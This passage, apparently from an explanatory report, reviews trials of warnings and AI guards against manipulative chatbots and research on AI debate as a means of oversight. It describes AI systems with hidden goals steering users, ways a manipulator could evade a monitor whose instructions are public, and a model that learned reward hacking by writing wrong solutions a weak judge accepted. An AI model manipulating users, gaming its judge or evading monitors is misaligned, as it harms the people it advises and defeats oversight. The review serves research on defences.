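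| Text against one specific claim | 0.74 standard deviations | 0.28 left after 29 days | Low, but each claim needs its own text | Only useful if somebody knows the claim in advance |
| Media literacy tips | Better detection of false headlines, by 0.20 standard deviations | – | Very low | Anyone who reads them |
| Accuracy prompt | Less willingness to share false headlines; no clear gain in judging claims alone | – | Very low | Little effect on inattentive people |
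| "AI-generated" label | None detected on political text or chats; less belief in misleading images, by 0.14 standard deviations | – | Low if the maker discloses the AI, higher if a platform has to detect it | Content whose origin somebody discloses or detects |
| Fact-check label or community note | Less belief in false content and less sharing of it | – | People's time for every claim | Public posts, often after a claim has spread |
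| Warning that chatbots can persuade | About half as much belief change, perhaps less | Only measured straight after the chat | Almost nothing | Any chatbot user, if somebody shows the warning |

For a chatbot like Ana's, the warning is the hardest baseline to beat. Suppose a conversation shifts unprotected people by 10 points and warned people by 5. A guard that reduces the shift to 6 would look successful in a trial without a warning group, even though the four-sentence warning works better. If the warning only reduced the shift to 7 or 8 points, the same guard would beat it. The guard might also be the better choice if the warning made people ignore honest advisors.

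The warning's main weakness is that somebody has to show it. The company behind a manipulative chatbot has little reason to, and a propagandist running an open-source model on a laptop can ignore a law requiring the warning. A browser or phone could instead show it whenever the user opens a chatbot, without needing to read the conversation.

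## Trials of AI guards that watch a conversation and warn the user

An AI guard can react to what a chatbot writes, unlike a warning shown in advance, which is the same for every conversation. In 2026, three teams tested guards on people who were talking to a manipulative AI. All three guards reduced the AI's influence, but some had much more help than others in detecting the manipulation, and only one team checked how its guard affected conversations with honest assistants.

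### Four decisions with a warden

In their trial of wardens, Wachowiak and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the manipulator and an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the guard. Participants chose one of two job candidates, one of three investment funds and one of two business plans, and decided which of their files a coding assistant could open. Each decision had a better and a worse answer. In the investment task, for example, the manipulative broker pushed a fund that paid it a high fee but was not the best one for the participant.

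The manipulative AI got its intended decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, a drop of 35 points. The drop was 45 points for the investment, 39 for the files and 38 for the business plan. Hiring had a drop of only 19 points, which could have been due to chance.

The warden's published instructions list signs of manipulation to look for, such as false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and growing pressure after the user resists. They tell it to stay silent when a request seems routine, and they don't mention the AI's hidden goal. In one conversation, the warden told a participant that the AI was using guilt and peer pressure to push the riskier business plan.

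The warden did worst on hiring, the decision most like voting because people have to choose a person from an incomplete record. It protected people least there, and it often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' weaknesses for steering. In one false alarm, the warden objected that the AI had raised doubts about a candidate just after the participant said they preferred that candidate. A good advisor would also raise doubts at that point if they were justified.

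Across all four tasks, people talking to an honest assistant made the right decision 8.6 points less often when they had a warden. This is far less than 35 points, so the warden did more than make people distrust AI in general. Some of the additional wrong decisions were also harmless. In the file task, participants who refused to open a folder usually offered to upload the specific files or paste in the text, which let the assistant do its job while exposing less of their data. In the business plan task, the warden moved people towards the better plan even when the assistant was honest.

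The investment losses were more serious. The honest assistant recommended the fund with the best average return, which participants had been asked to aim for. The warden sometimes treated this as manipulation and reinforced the worries of people already nervous about the worst case.

### How common manipulation has to be

Whether a guard does more good than harm depends on how many conversations are manipulative. Suppose that a successful manipulation is as bad as a good decision lost to a false alarm. If 20 of every 100 conversations are manipulative, the warden prevents 7 successful manipulations (35% of 20) and spoils about 7 good decisions (8.6% of 80). Below that share, it does more harm than good.

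If p is the share of manipulative conversations, the benefits and harms are equal when 35.0 × p = 8.6 × (1 − p), so p = 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a third AI played the user. In these, the warden cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also cut honest assistants' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives a break-even share of 14.8 / 37.1, or about 40%.

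One kind of mistake is often worse than the other. If a wrong steer is w times as bad as a lost good decision, the break-even share in the trial with people becomes 8.6 / (8.6 + 35w).

| Badness of a wrong steer compared with a lost good decision | Break-even share, people | Break-even share, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% | 57% |
| Equally bad | 20% | 40% |
| Five times as bad | 5% | 12% |
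| Ten times as bad | 2% | 6% |

A guard against fraud can be worthwhile even if fraud is rare, because a victim may lose her savings while a false alarm may only delay a payment. But if a false alarm puts Ana off the candidate who would suit her better, she votes as she would have if her chatbot had manipulated her. The two mistakes are then about equally bad, and the break-even share is near 20%. With the smaller benefit from the hiring task, it would be at least 31%, because false alarms there did more damage than average.

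If only 2% of Ana's conversations were manipulative, the warden would be worth having only if a wrong steer were at least about 12 times as bad as a lost good decision. A companion chatbot with a hidden sponsor might steer her much more often, so it may make sense to use a guard with some chatbots and not others.

These percentages are uncertain because the trial included only about 240 decisions made with an honest assistant. If half of them involved a warden and roughly 80% were good, chance alone could change the 8.6-point loss by about ten points in either direction. The break-even share for equally bad mistakes could then be anywhere from zero to about 35%. If a quarter of the lost decisions did no harm, the estimated break-even share would fall to about 16%.

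In the simulations, a warden weaker than the manipulator still provided most of the protection of an equally capable one, which is encouraging if persuaders improve faster than wardens. The manipulator succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% of the time against a warden as capable as the manipulator. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so a weak warden might help people less.

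### Better choices without more awareness

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and prepare a work presentation about social media. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and used a manipulative pattern in 10 of its 28 replies. For example, it praised one hotel warmly and dismissed another in a single sentence, although the favoured hotel was more expensive and had worse reviews.

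The researchers compared five groups of 30. One group had no protection. Two received a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also did an exercise in writing a manipulative message. In the other two groups, the animated dog barked when it detected a pattern and asked a question about the reply. One of these groups could dismiss the question, and the other had to write an answer before continuing.

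| Group | Steered suggestions accepted | Manipulative replies flagged by participants |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required an answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss produced a statistically significant reduction in acceptance of the chatbot's suggestion. In the group that saw this warning, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the unprotected group. Requiring a written answer had no detectable extra benefit, perhaps because it left people with less attention for the suggestion, though the researchers didn't measure attention.

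The briefings may have worked too. Acceptance was about 12 points lower with them, but groups of 30 are too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. The gap of about six points between the dismissable warning and a briefing could also easily be chance, so the trial does not show that the warning was better.

Participants almost never noticed the manipulation. They could flag any suspicious reply, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. People who saw the dog bark may have thought it pointless to flag the same reply themselves. But when asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, the group with the dismissable warning gave a slightly lower rating than the unprotected group (3.1 versus 3.5 out of 7). The warnings changed people's choices but did not increase their reported awareness of manipulation.

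Noticing manipulation doesn't guarantee that people will resist it either. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human feelings or memories more often than any other pattern, but only 14% of the time, and they accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged flattery 4% of the time and accepted 77% of the suggestions that followed it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an earlier shopping experiment in which people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

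A citizen's shield should ideally both prevent bad choices and improve the citizen's own judgment. If Ana avoids a bad choice because a dog barked, she is protected that time, but she may be no better at judging the next chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a guard like theirs adds a second layer of persuasion, which someone with bad intentions could use to steer people. For example, if the challenger's campaign controlled the dog, it could make the dog bark whenever Ana's chatbot said something good about the mayor.

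The guard also had an easier task than it would have in real use. It was not told which replies would be manipulative, but its instructions defined the same five patterns that the researchers had written into the chatbot's script. For example, the script required the chatbot to give the favoured option two or three sentences and the other option exactly one, and the guard was instructed to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other.

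Even so, in the group with the dismissable warning, the guard missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted patterns and raised an average of 4.1 alerts on the other 18 replies. Judged by the script, it caught about 87% of the patterns and wrongly flagged about 23% of the other replies. About two thirds of its warnings were right, because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If only 2% were manipulative, as in Ana's month of messages, only about 7% of the warnings would be right at the same error rates.

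The trial doesn't show how much harm false alarms did, because it measured acceptance only for suggestions that followed a manipulative pattern. Some of those suggestions may also have been good. The hotel recommendation was bad advice, but a suggestion about the Louvre can be sensible even if it follows a compliment.

### A guard that read the manipulator's plan

The largest reduction came from DISARM, an interface that did not have to detect manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on topics such as managing their money. The AI had a harmful hidden goal, such as making risky financial decisions seem attractive. For about half of the participants, DISARM interrupted after the AI's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled manipulative replies, and people could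 click on one to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden incentive explained.

Participants rated how true a statement was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the view the AI was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Allowing for differences between topics, DISARM reduced the shift by 12.1 points, with a plausible range from about 8 to 16.

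Before each reply, the manipulative AI had to choose its tactic and incentive, and DISARM took its labels from this plan. A guard on Ana's phone could not get labels this way, because no manipulator would reveal its plan.

Smith and colleagues had tried a language model that worked only from the text, but abandoned it. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and the team measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, and between 0.01 and 0.11 for the model compared with them. If even trained readers often disagree about which tactic a reply uses, a better model might not solve the problem. A guard may still recognise that something is wrong without naming the tactic correctly, as the warden often did.

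The manipulator's instructions to back off when a participant resisted may also have made DISARM look more effective. If the labels led people to object, the manipulating AI would have put less pressure on them, whereas a determined manipulator might have tried another approach. The trial had no honest assistant, so it didn't show how people would react to mistaken labels.

People who saw the labels thought much worse of the AI's ethics and intentions, but their willingness to act on its advice fell less. In about 40% of their messages, they continued the conversation without resisting. They challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5% of messages and argued with what it said about six times as often. People who went along with the AI more often tended to move further towards its view, though this may only mean that people who already agreed had less reason to object.

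### What the manipulators did not know

| | Wardens | AI Watchdog | DISARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the guard found manipulation | Read the conversation, with a general list of warning signs | Read each exchange, with definitions of the five scripted patterns | Read the manipulator's plan |
| Whether the guard knew the hidden goal | No | No, but it knew the kinds of manipulation | Yes |
| Whether the manipulator knew about the guard | Its published instructions don't mention one | No sign that it did; the script fixed when each pattern appeared | No sign that it did; both groups had the same AI |
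| Whether it adapted | To the user's replies, but not deliberately to the guard | Its wording changed, but its schedule did not | It backed off when users resisted |
| Honest assistants in the trial | Yes | No | No |

None of the trials included an attacker trying to get past the guard, so they don't test the earlier argument that an attacker can try out messages in private until one gets through. The warden's instructions are public, and a manipulator could use them as a list of things to avoid. Avoiding them might not make it much less successful, since Akbulut and colleagues found that a model was about as successful without instructions to manipulate as with them.

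Attackers could also choose techniques that guards recognise poorly. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 23 persuasion techniques in AI-written texts. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and combined how many cases a model caught with how often its detections were correct. The models were consistently good at recognising appeals to fear and to authority, but several scored below 0.2 on red herrings (irrelevant points that distract from the issue) and on attacks on someone's reputation.

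On Tuesday, Ana's chatbot kept questioning whether a candidate was up to the job, which is an attack on reputation. This test used older models than the warden trial did, and newer ones may do better. But doubts about a candidate's competence are also normal in honest political conversation, so a better detector would still have to distinguish fair doubts from unfair ones.

### When the checker is wrong

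Some guards would check facts instead of looking for manipulative techniques. Research on AI fact-checkers shows what can happen when people believe a guard that makes mistakes.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. For the true headlines, it was right only 15% of the time, unsure 65%, and wrong 20%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses these data, puts the model's overall accuracy at 52% by counting every "unsure" as an error.

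The AI's checks did not improve people's discernment. It was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because readers believed more of the true headlines. This suggests that the AI's skill with false headlines was of little use because readers mainly needed help with the true ones, which the AI rarely confirmed.

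The AI's mistakes also misled people. Belief in true headlines that it called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by about 9 points. Some readers seem to have taken "unsure" as a sign that the headline might be true. If Ana's shield says that it cannot confirm a rumour about the mayor, she could become more likely to believe it.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and current models can search the web for recent news. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with live search on 705 Americans. The chatbot's instructions and the news outlets it could search gave it a left-wing or right-wing slant. Correct checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed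 from the reader's. But wrong and inconclusive checks also changed how much people trusted the news, so a more accurate checker can still mislead the people who rely on it when it makes a mistake.

When a true headline was far from a reader's own politics, a chatbot's correct check raised trust in the headline more if the chatbot seemed moderate than if its politics were also far from the reader's. This suggests that a supporter of the mayor might be more willing to accept bad news about her if the shield that confirms it doesn't seem to favour the challenger.

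*CANDY* (2025) found that AI help made people at every level of education better at fact-checking Chinese misinformation. On claims from after 2023, a model alone was right 71% of the time, while people using the model and web search were right 77% to 87% of the time, depending on their education. They must have corrected some of the model's mistakes, perhaps because they could look up other sources.

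Explanations can make a false verdict more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), people who read deceptive AI explanations judged headlines 14 points less accurately than they had without feedback. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites similar evidence that a convincing but wrong explanation left readers worse off than no explanation, and that showing them passages from the sources was safer. Ana's shield might therefore do better to show her the citywide police figures than to write its own explanation of why Thursday's leaflet misleads.

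This would be harder for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, such as many claims about what a candidate's housing plan will do. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* also reports that in a competition between automated fact-checkers, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

### A guard or four sentences

The plain warning that Orchinik and Rand tested reduced belief change by about half on one calculation and a quarter on another. The warden reduced the manipulator's success by 54%, the dog's dismissable warning reduced acceptance by 25%, and DISARM reduced belief change by 78%. These percentages describe different things, so ranking the measures by them would be a mistake.

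The warning and DISARM trials measured changes in belief. The other two trials counted choices, and some people would have made the wrong choice even without any AI. If 25% of participants in the warden trial would have done so, the manipulator added about 40 percentage points and the warden removed 35 of them, or almost 90% of the manipulator's effect. The trial had no group that decided without AI, so the true figure is unknown.

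Before DISARM labeled any messages, it showed people a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which is very similar to a plain warning. DISARM's percentage includes the effects of both the notice and the labels, and the trial can't separate them. The notice might account for much of the benefit.

Some evidence, all from simulations, suggests that specific advice protects users better than a general warning alone. Wachowiak and colleagues compared wardens that explained the problem with wardens that could only send a fixed notice of risk. The manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower against the wardens that explained. Giving the simulated user a standing instruction to be sceptical, which is similar to a one-off warning, worked nearly as well as the wardens, although several wardens did better. The simulated users followed advice very closely, so real people might benefit less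 from the explanations.

The only direct comparison with people is between the dog's warnings and the briefings, and it was too small to show which was better. One practical advantage of a guard over both a briefing and a plain warning is that it can warn the user at the moment of a decision. But all three teams measured its effects within a single session, which was too short for users to tire of it.

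None of the three teams ran a fair trial, which would give one group the four-sentence warning, a second group a guard and a third group both, with honest assistants in every group.

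## Whether AI debate favours the truth enough to support a citizen's advisor

With a guard, Ana has to trust one AI's opinion of another. AI debate might remove that need. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI, which is close to the purpose of a citizen's advisor. If debate works as hoped, Ana could get true answers from systems that know far more than she does, even if she trusts neither of them.

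### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems to be honest on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two AI debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

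"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until neither debater can change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped after the objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

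The debaters follow only the line of argument on which they disagree, instead of listing everything there is to say about the two places, and a debater can win by refuting a single point. This is the basis for the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to make every part of a false story fit the facts, while the opponent only needs to find one part that doesn't. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as a hypothesis to test.

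"AI Safety via Debate" reports a first test using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple AI model that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The dishonest debater had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, it could change its claim during the game, and the judge's accuracy was only 74.4%. The test also prevented both debaters from lying about the pixels, a safeguard missing from debates in words, where a debater can misstate almost anything.

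### What the proof assumes

In theory, debate could let a judge check far more than she could read. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers, but the same method works on a city budget.

Suppose a budget has 1,024 lines and a debater gives a false total. The opponent asks for the totals of the first 512 lines and the last 512. If these don't add up to the claimed total, the judge can see the error. If they do, at least one of them is false, and the opponent picks a false one and asks for the totals of its two halves. After ten rounds, the debaters disagree about a single line, which the judge looks up in the published budget. She has checked ten short sums and one line instead of adding up 1,024 numbers.

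In the general result, a judge who can only check finished answers can handle the class of problems called NP, in which every correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check quickly. With debate, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

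The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, that the judge never makes a mistake on the final step, and that the question has a definite answer. None of these assumptions holds for Ana and two chatbots, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They also list reasons debate could fail with human judges. A judge may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what she already believes, and may be unable to weigh many weak pieces of evidence together when the debate pursues only one.

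### Arguments too long to check

The assumption about computing power caused the most trouble. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop most of them.

In one of these tricks, which resembles Thursday's leaflet, a dishonest debater makes only correct claims that together give a false impression, so the honest debater has no false claim to attack. The new rules let the honest debater argue instead about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said. Another trick is to use an ambiguous phrase and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, the rules require saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adjust its answer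 to fit.

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments for a false conclusion with a few wrong steps that neither debater can find. In a simplified example, the question is whether an enormous number has prime factors. Mathematicians can prove that it does without knowing what they are. The dishonest debater picks a smaller number and argues that there are no prime factors below it and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't say which one without finding the factors, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

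A long argument with a hard-to-find error looks almost the same to a judge as an honest one. Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error, so she will usually find nothing wrong, just as she would with a true argument. In both cases, one debater tells her the argument is sound and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for every physics question the two researchers studied.

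Ana's question about her rent could lead to the same problem. A ten-year forecast of a housing plan's effects may depend on hundreds of assumptions about building costs, interest rates and how many people move to the city. An expert may be right to think the forecast is absurd without being able to say which assumptions are wrong. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many more things than they can prove step by step to a layperson.

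One response is to require a complete argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets out rules that give the honest side the advantage even when its computing power is limited. But the debaters have to write out every step in a form that a person could judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

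*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which debater has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. The prover must then say that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. If the argument contains a flaw that neither side can find, the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is wrong. The estimator therefore wins by giving low probabilities, and the false claim fails.

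The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover. In exchange, the method rejects some true claims, because it can only accept stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. For example, a conclusion that needs 20 independent steps to be true is 82% likely if each step is 99% likely, but only 36% likely if each is 95% likely. The method rejects an argument like this even if it is correct, and can accept the conclusion only if the prover finds a more stable argument for it. In an advisor, rejecting a true claim would be a kind of false alarm.

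Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove these properties mathematically and report no experiments. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

### What happens with real judges

In the early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research. Short debates about reading comprehension questions did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a text the judge couldn't see, and found that debate worked better than a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that more persuasive debaters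 helped them more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without hidden information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly.

These questions were about texts on which few people have firm opinions, but people often have firm opinions about elections. Two later experiments used claims that many of the judges were already wrong about. Each compared debate with a single AI adviser, which was assigned an answer to argue for without regard to whether it was true.

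In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges online, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus, to assess claims about COVID-19 from a set of 121. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources debated each claim, and the judges could question the debaters over three rounds.

Carro and colleagues used 10 scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The study had 507 participants across five conditions.

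The table shows the percentage of judgements that were correct before and after.

| Judges | With debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Judges with sceptical views on COVID-19 | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, individual judges | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
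| Groups voting, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 → 65.3 | – |

Debate helped sceptics about as much as it helped everyone else, although among sceptics its advantage over the single adviser could have been due to chance. Among judges with mainstream views, debate was also less likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

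The gains are still modest. After a debate about COVID-19, three judgements in ten were wrong. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judges' final accuracy was 57.6%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. They began below 50%, so some of their improvement may only mean that the debate made them doubt a false belief. Very confident judgements were more accurate, at 75%, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident.

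The single advisor is also a weak baseline, because it argued for the false answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' results let us estimate how accurate an advisor would need to be to match debate. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the advisor argued for the true answer and about 37% of the time when it argued for the false one. If the advisor is right on a share p of claims, judges would be right (37 + 47p)% of the time, which equals the 70% achieved with debate when p is about 0.7. An advisor that was right more often than that would have served these judges better than a debate. Debate therefore helps protect Ana against a dishonest advisor, and is most useful when she has little idea whether hers is honest.

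### Style, length and weaker judges

Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit a bias by repeating early information, hiding logical fallacies, using jargon, or writing more.

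These styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range from about 3 to 14. The researchers gave them to the side accusing the real culprit as often as to the other side. Liu and colleagues had kept only the manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the result applies to an attacker who tests arguments in advance, as a campaign could. The effects might cancel out if both debaters used the same tricks, but the experiment did not test that.

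Ana might have an AI judge the debate for her, but the results of doing this are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% without a debate to 90.4% with one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a model small enough for many personal devices, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A small private judge on Ana's phone could therefore be less accurate with a debate than without one.

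The alternative is to use debate in training, as Irving and colleagues intended, so that Ana only reads the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. One copy of a model wrote solutions, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

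The debate training worked only when the critic's objections had a length limit. Otherwise the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably turn out this way unless developers restrict the players. In mathematics, researchers can also notice when the judge is fooled because they have the correct answers, but nobody has a list of correct answers for housing policy.

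### When only one side speaks

Debate would be unnecessary if the truth had an advantage even in a one-sided conversation. In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which suggested that the truth might have this advantage. They have since tested whether talking to an AI can also increase that belief.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The difference in size between the two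 effects could have been due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o produced nearly the same result. Ginis seems to be right that these models can lead people into conspiracy theories as easily as out of them, at least when those people are undecided.

The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, hearing the case against the theory reduced people's willingness to share posts supporting it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that willingness by no more than about 9 points with any model.

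A simple instruction also helped. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for the conspiracy raised belief by 4.6 points, and its case against still lowered belief by 11 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people with selected facts, much as the burglary leaflet does. One newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for conspiracies, and belief fell by 14 points. Three others, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

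Corrections worked better than any of this. After the first experiment's misleading conversations, researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up lower than it had been at the start. This is encouraging for debate, because the second AI did what an honest opponent would do. But it had the researchers' backing and the first AI could not reply, advantages that an opponent in a debate does not have.

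### A claim about the housing budget

Suppose the challenger's campaign says that the mayor has cut the city's housing budget by 10%. Ana asks her advisor to stage a debate.

The first debater defends the claim by pointing out that the budget's housing line fell from 40 million last year to 36 million this year. The second debater answers that the city moved rent support to the social services department, where it now costs 6 million. Last year's 40 million included rent support, so the comparable figure for this year is 42 million, an increase of 5%. The first debater replies that prices also rose by 5%, so 42 million buys only what 40 million bought a year ago. The second debater accepts this, and the debate ends.

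Ana can check all the evidence that settled the question: two budget lines, a note about the transfer and the official inflation figure. She learns that, after inflation, the city is spending about the same on housing as before. Using only true numbers, either debater alone could have left her believing that spending had fallen 10% or risen 5%.

Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their own answers, and even agree, so one of Ana's debaters could have said from the start that spending was flat. Most of the experiments instead assigned each debater one of two fixed answers. If Ana had asked for a winner between "cut" and "increased", neither debater could have given the better answer.

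### When a condition is missing

This example works because the opponents are equally good, the records are public, Ana is willing to read, and the question has an answer. If any of these conditions were missing, the result would change.

If the second debater doesn't know about the transfer, Ana ends up believing in the 10% cut, perhaps more firmly than before because she thinks she has heard both sides. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model, so that neither is stronger. Two copies can still share a gap in their knowledge, and a disloyal provider could quietly give one worse instructions or fewer documents. Matching the debaters also doesn't help if both are far more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues that compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. At a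 given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but all four methods succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

Without a public record of the transfer, Ana has only one debater's word against the other's. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody may look at it. An advisor could still tell Ana that the point is unresolved and that the city has not published the figure, which is useful to know before an election. But a skilled debater might persuade her anyway, and rumours in the last days of a campaign often can't be checked against a public record.

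Citizens also have limited patience for debates. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes each, so Ana would spend more than 12 hours if she held a debate for each of the 67 warnings in her month of messages. Participants in the experiments were paid to read, and Liu and colleagues added a bonus for a correct verdict and prevented participants from skipping ahead. A voter has less reason to be careful, since one vote rarely decides anything. Ana would probably hold debates only on a few questions that matter to her, such as the housing plans.

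Nobody will know for years how those plans affected rents, so debates about them can't be scored in time to train the advisor or to find out whether its debates mislead people. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled, and that may be the honest answer here. But it is also easy to abuse, because a campaign with a weak plan would benefit if voters heard that all forecasts are uncertain.

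Whether the city should spend more on housing and less on police is partly a question of values, so there may be no fact that settles it. If a debate still ends with a winner, the advisor is telling Ana what to care about. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method that could be more useful for such questions, in which the two AI systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. For the housing budget, Ana might learn that spending is flat after inflation, that rent support has moved to another department, and that the candidates disagree about whether 42 million is enough. She can check the first two points and decide the third herself.

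## Experiments in which the assistant itself is biased

A debate protects Ana only when she asks for one. Most of the time she will ask her advisor a question and read a single answer. If the advisor is biased, that answer could influence her more than anything a campaign sends her.

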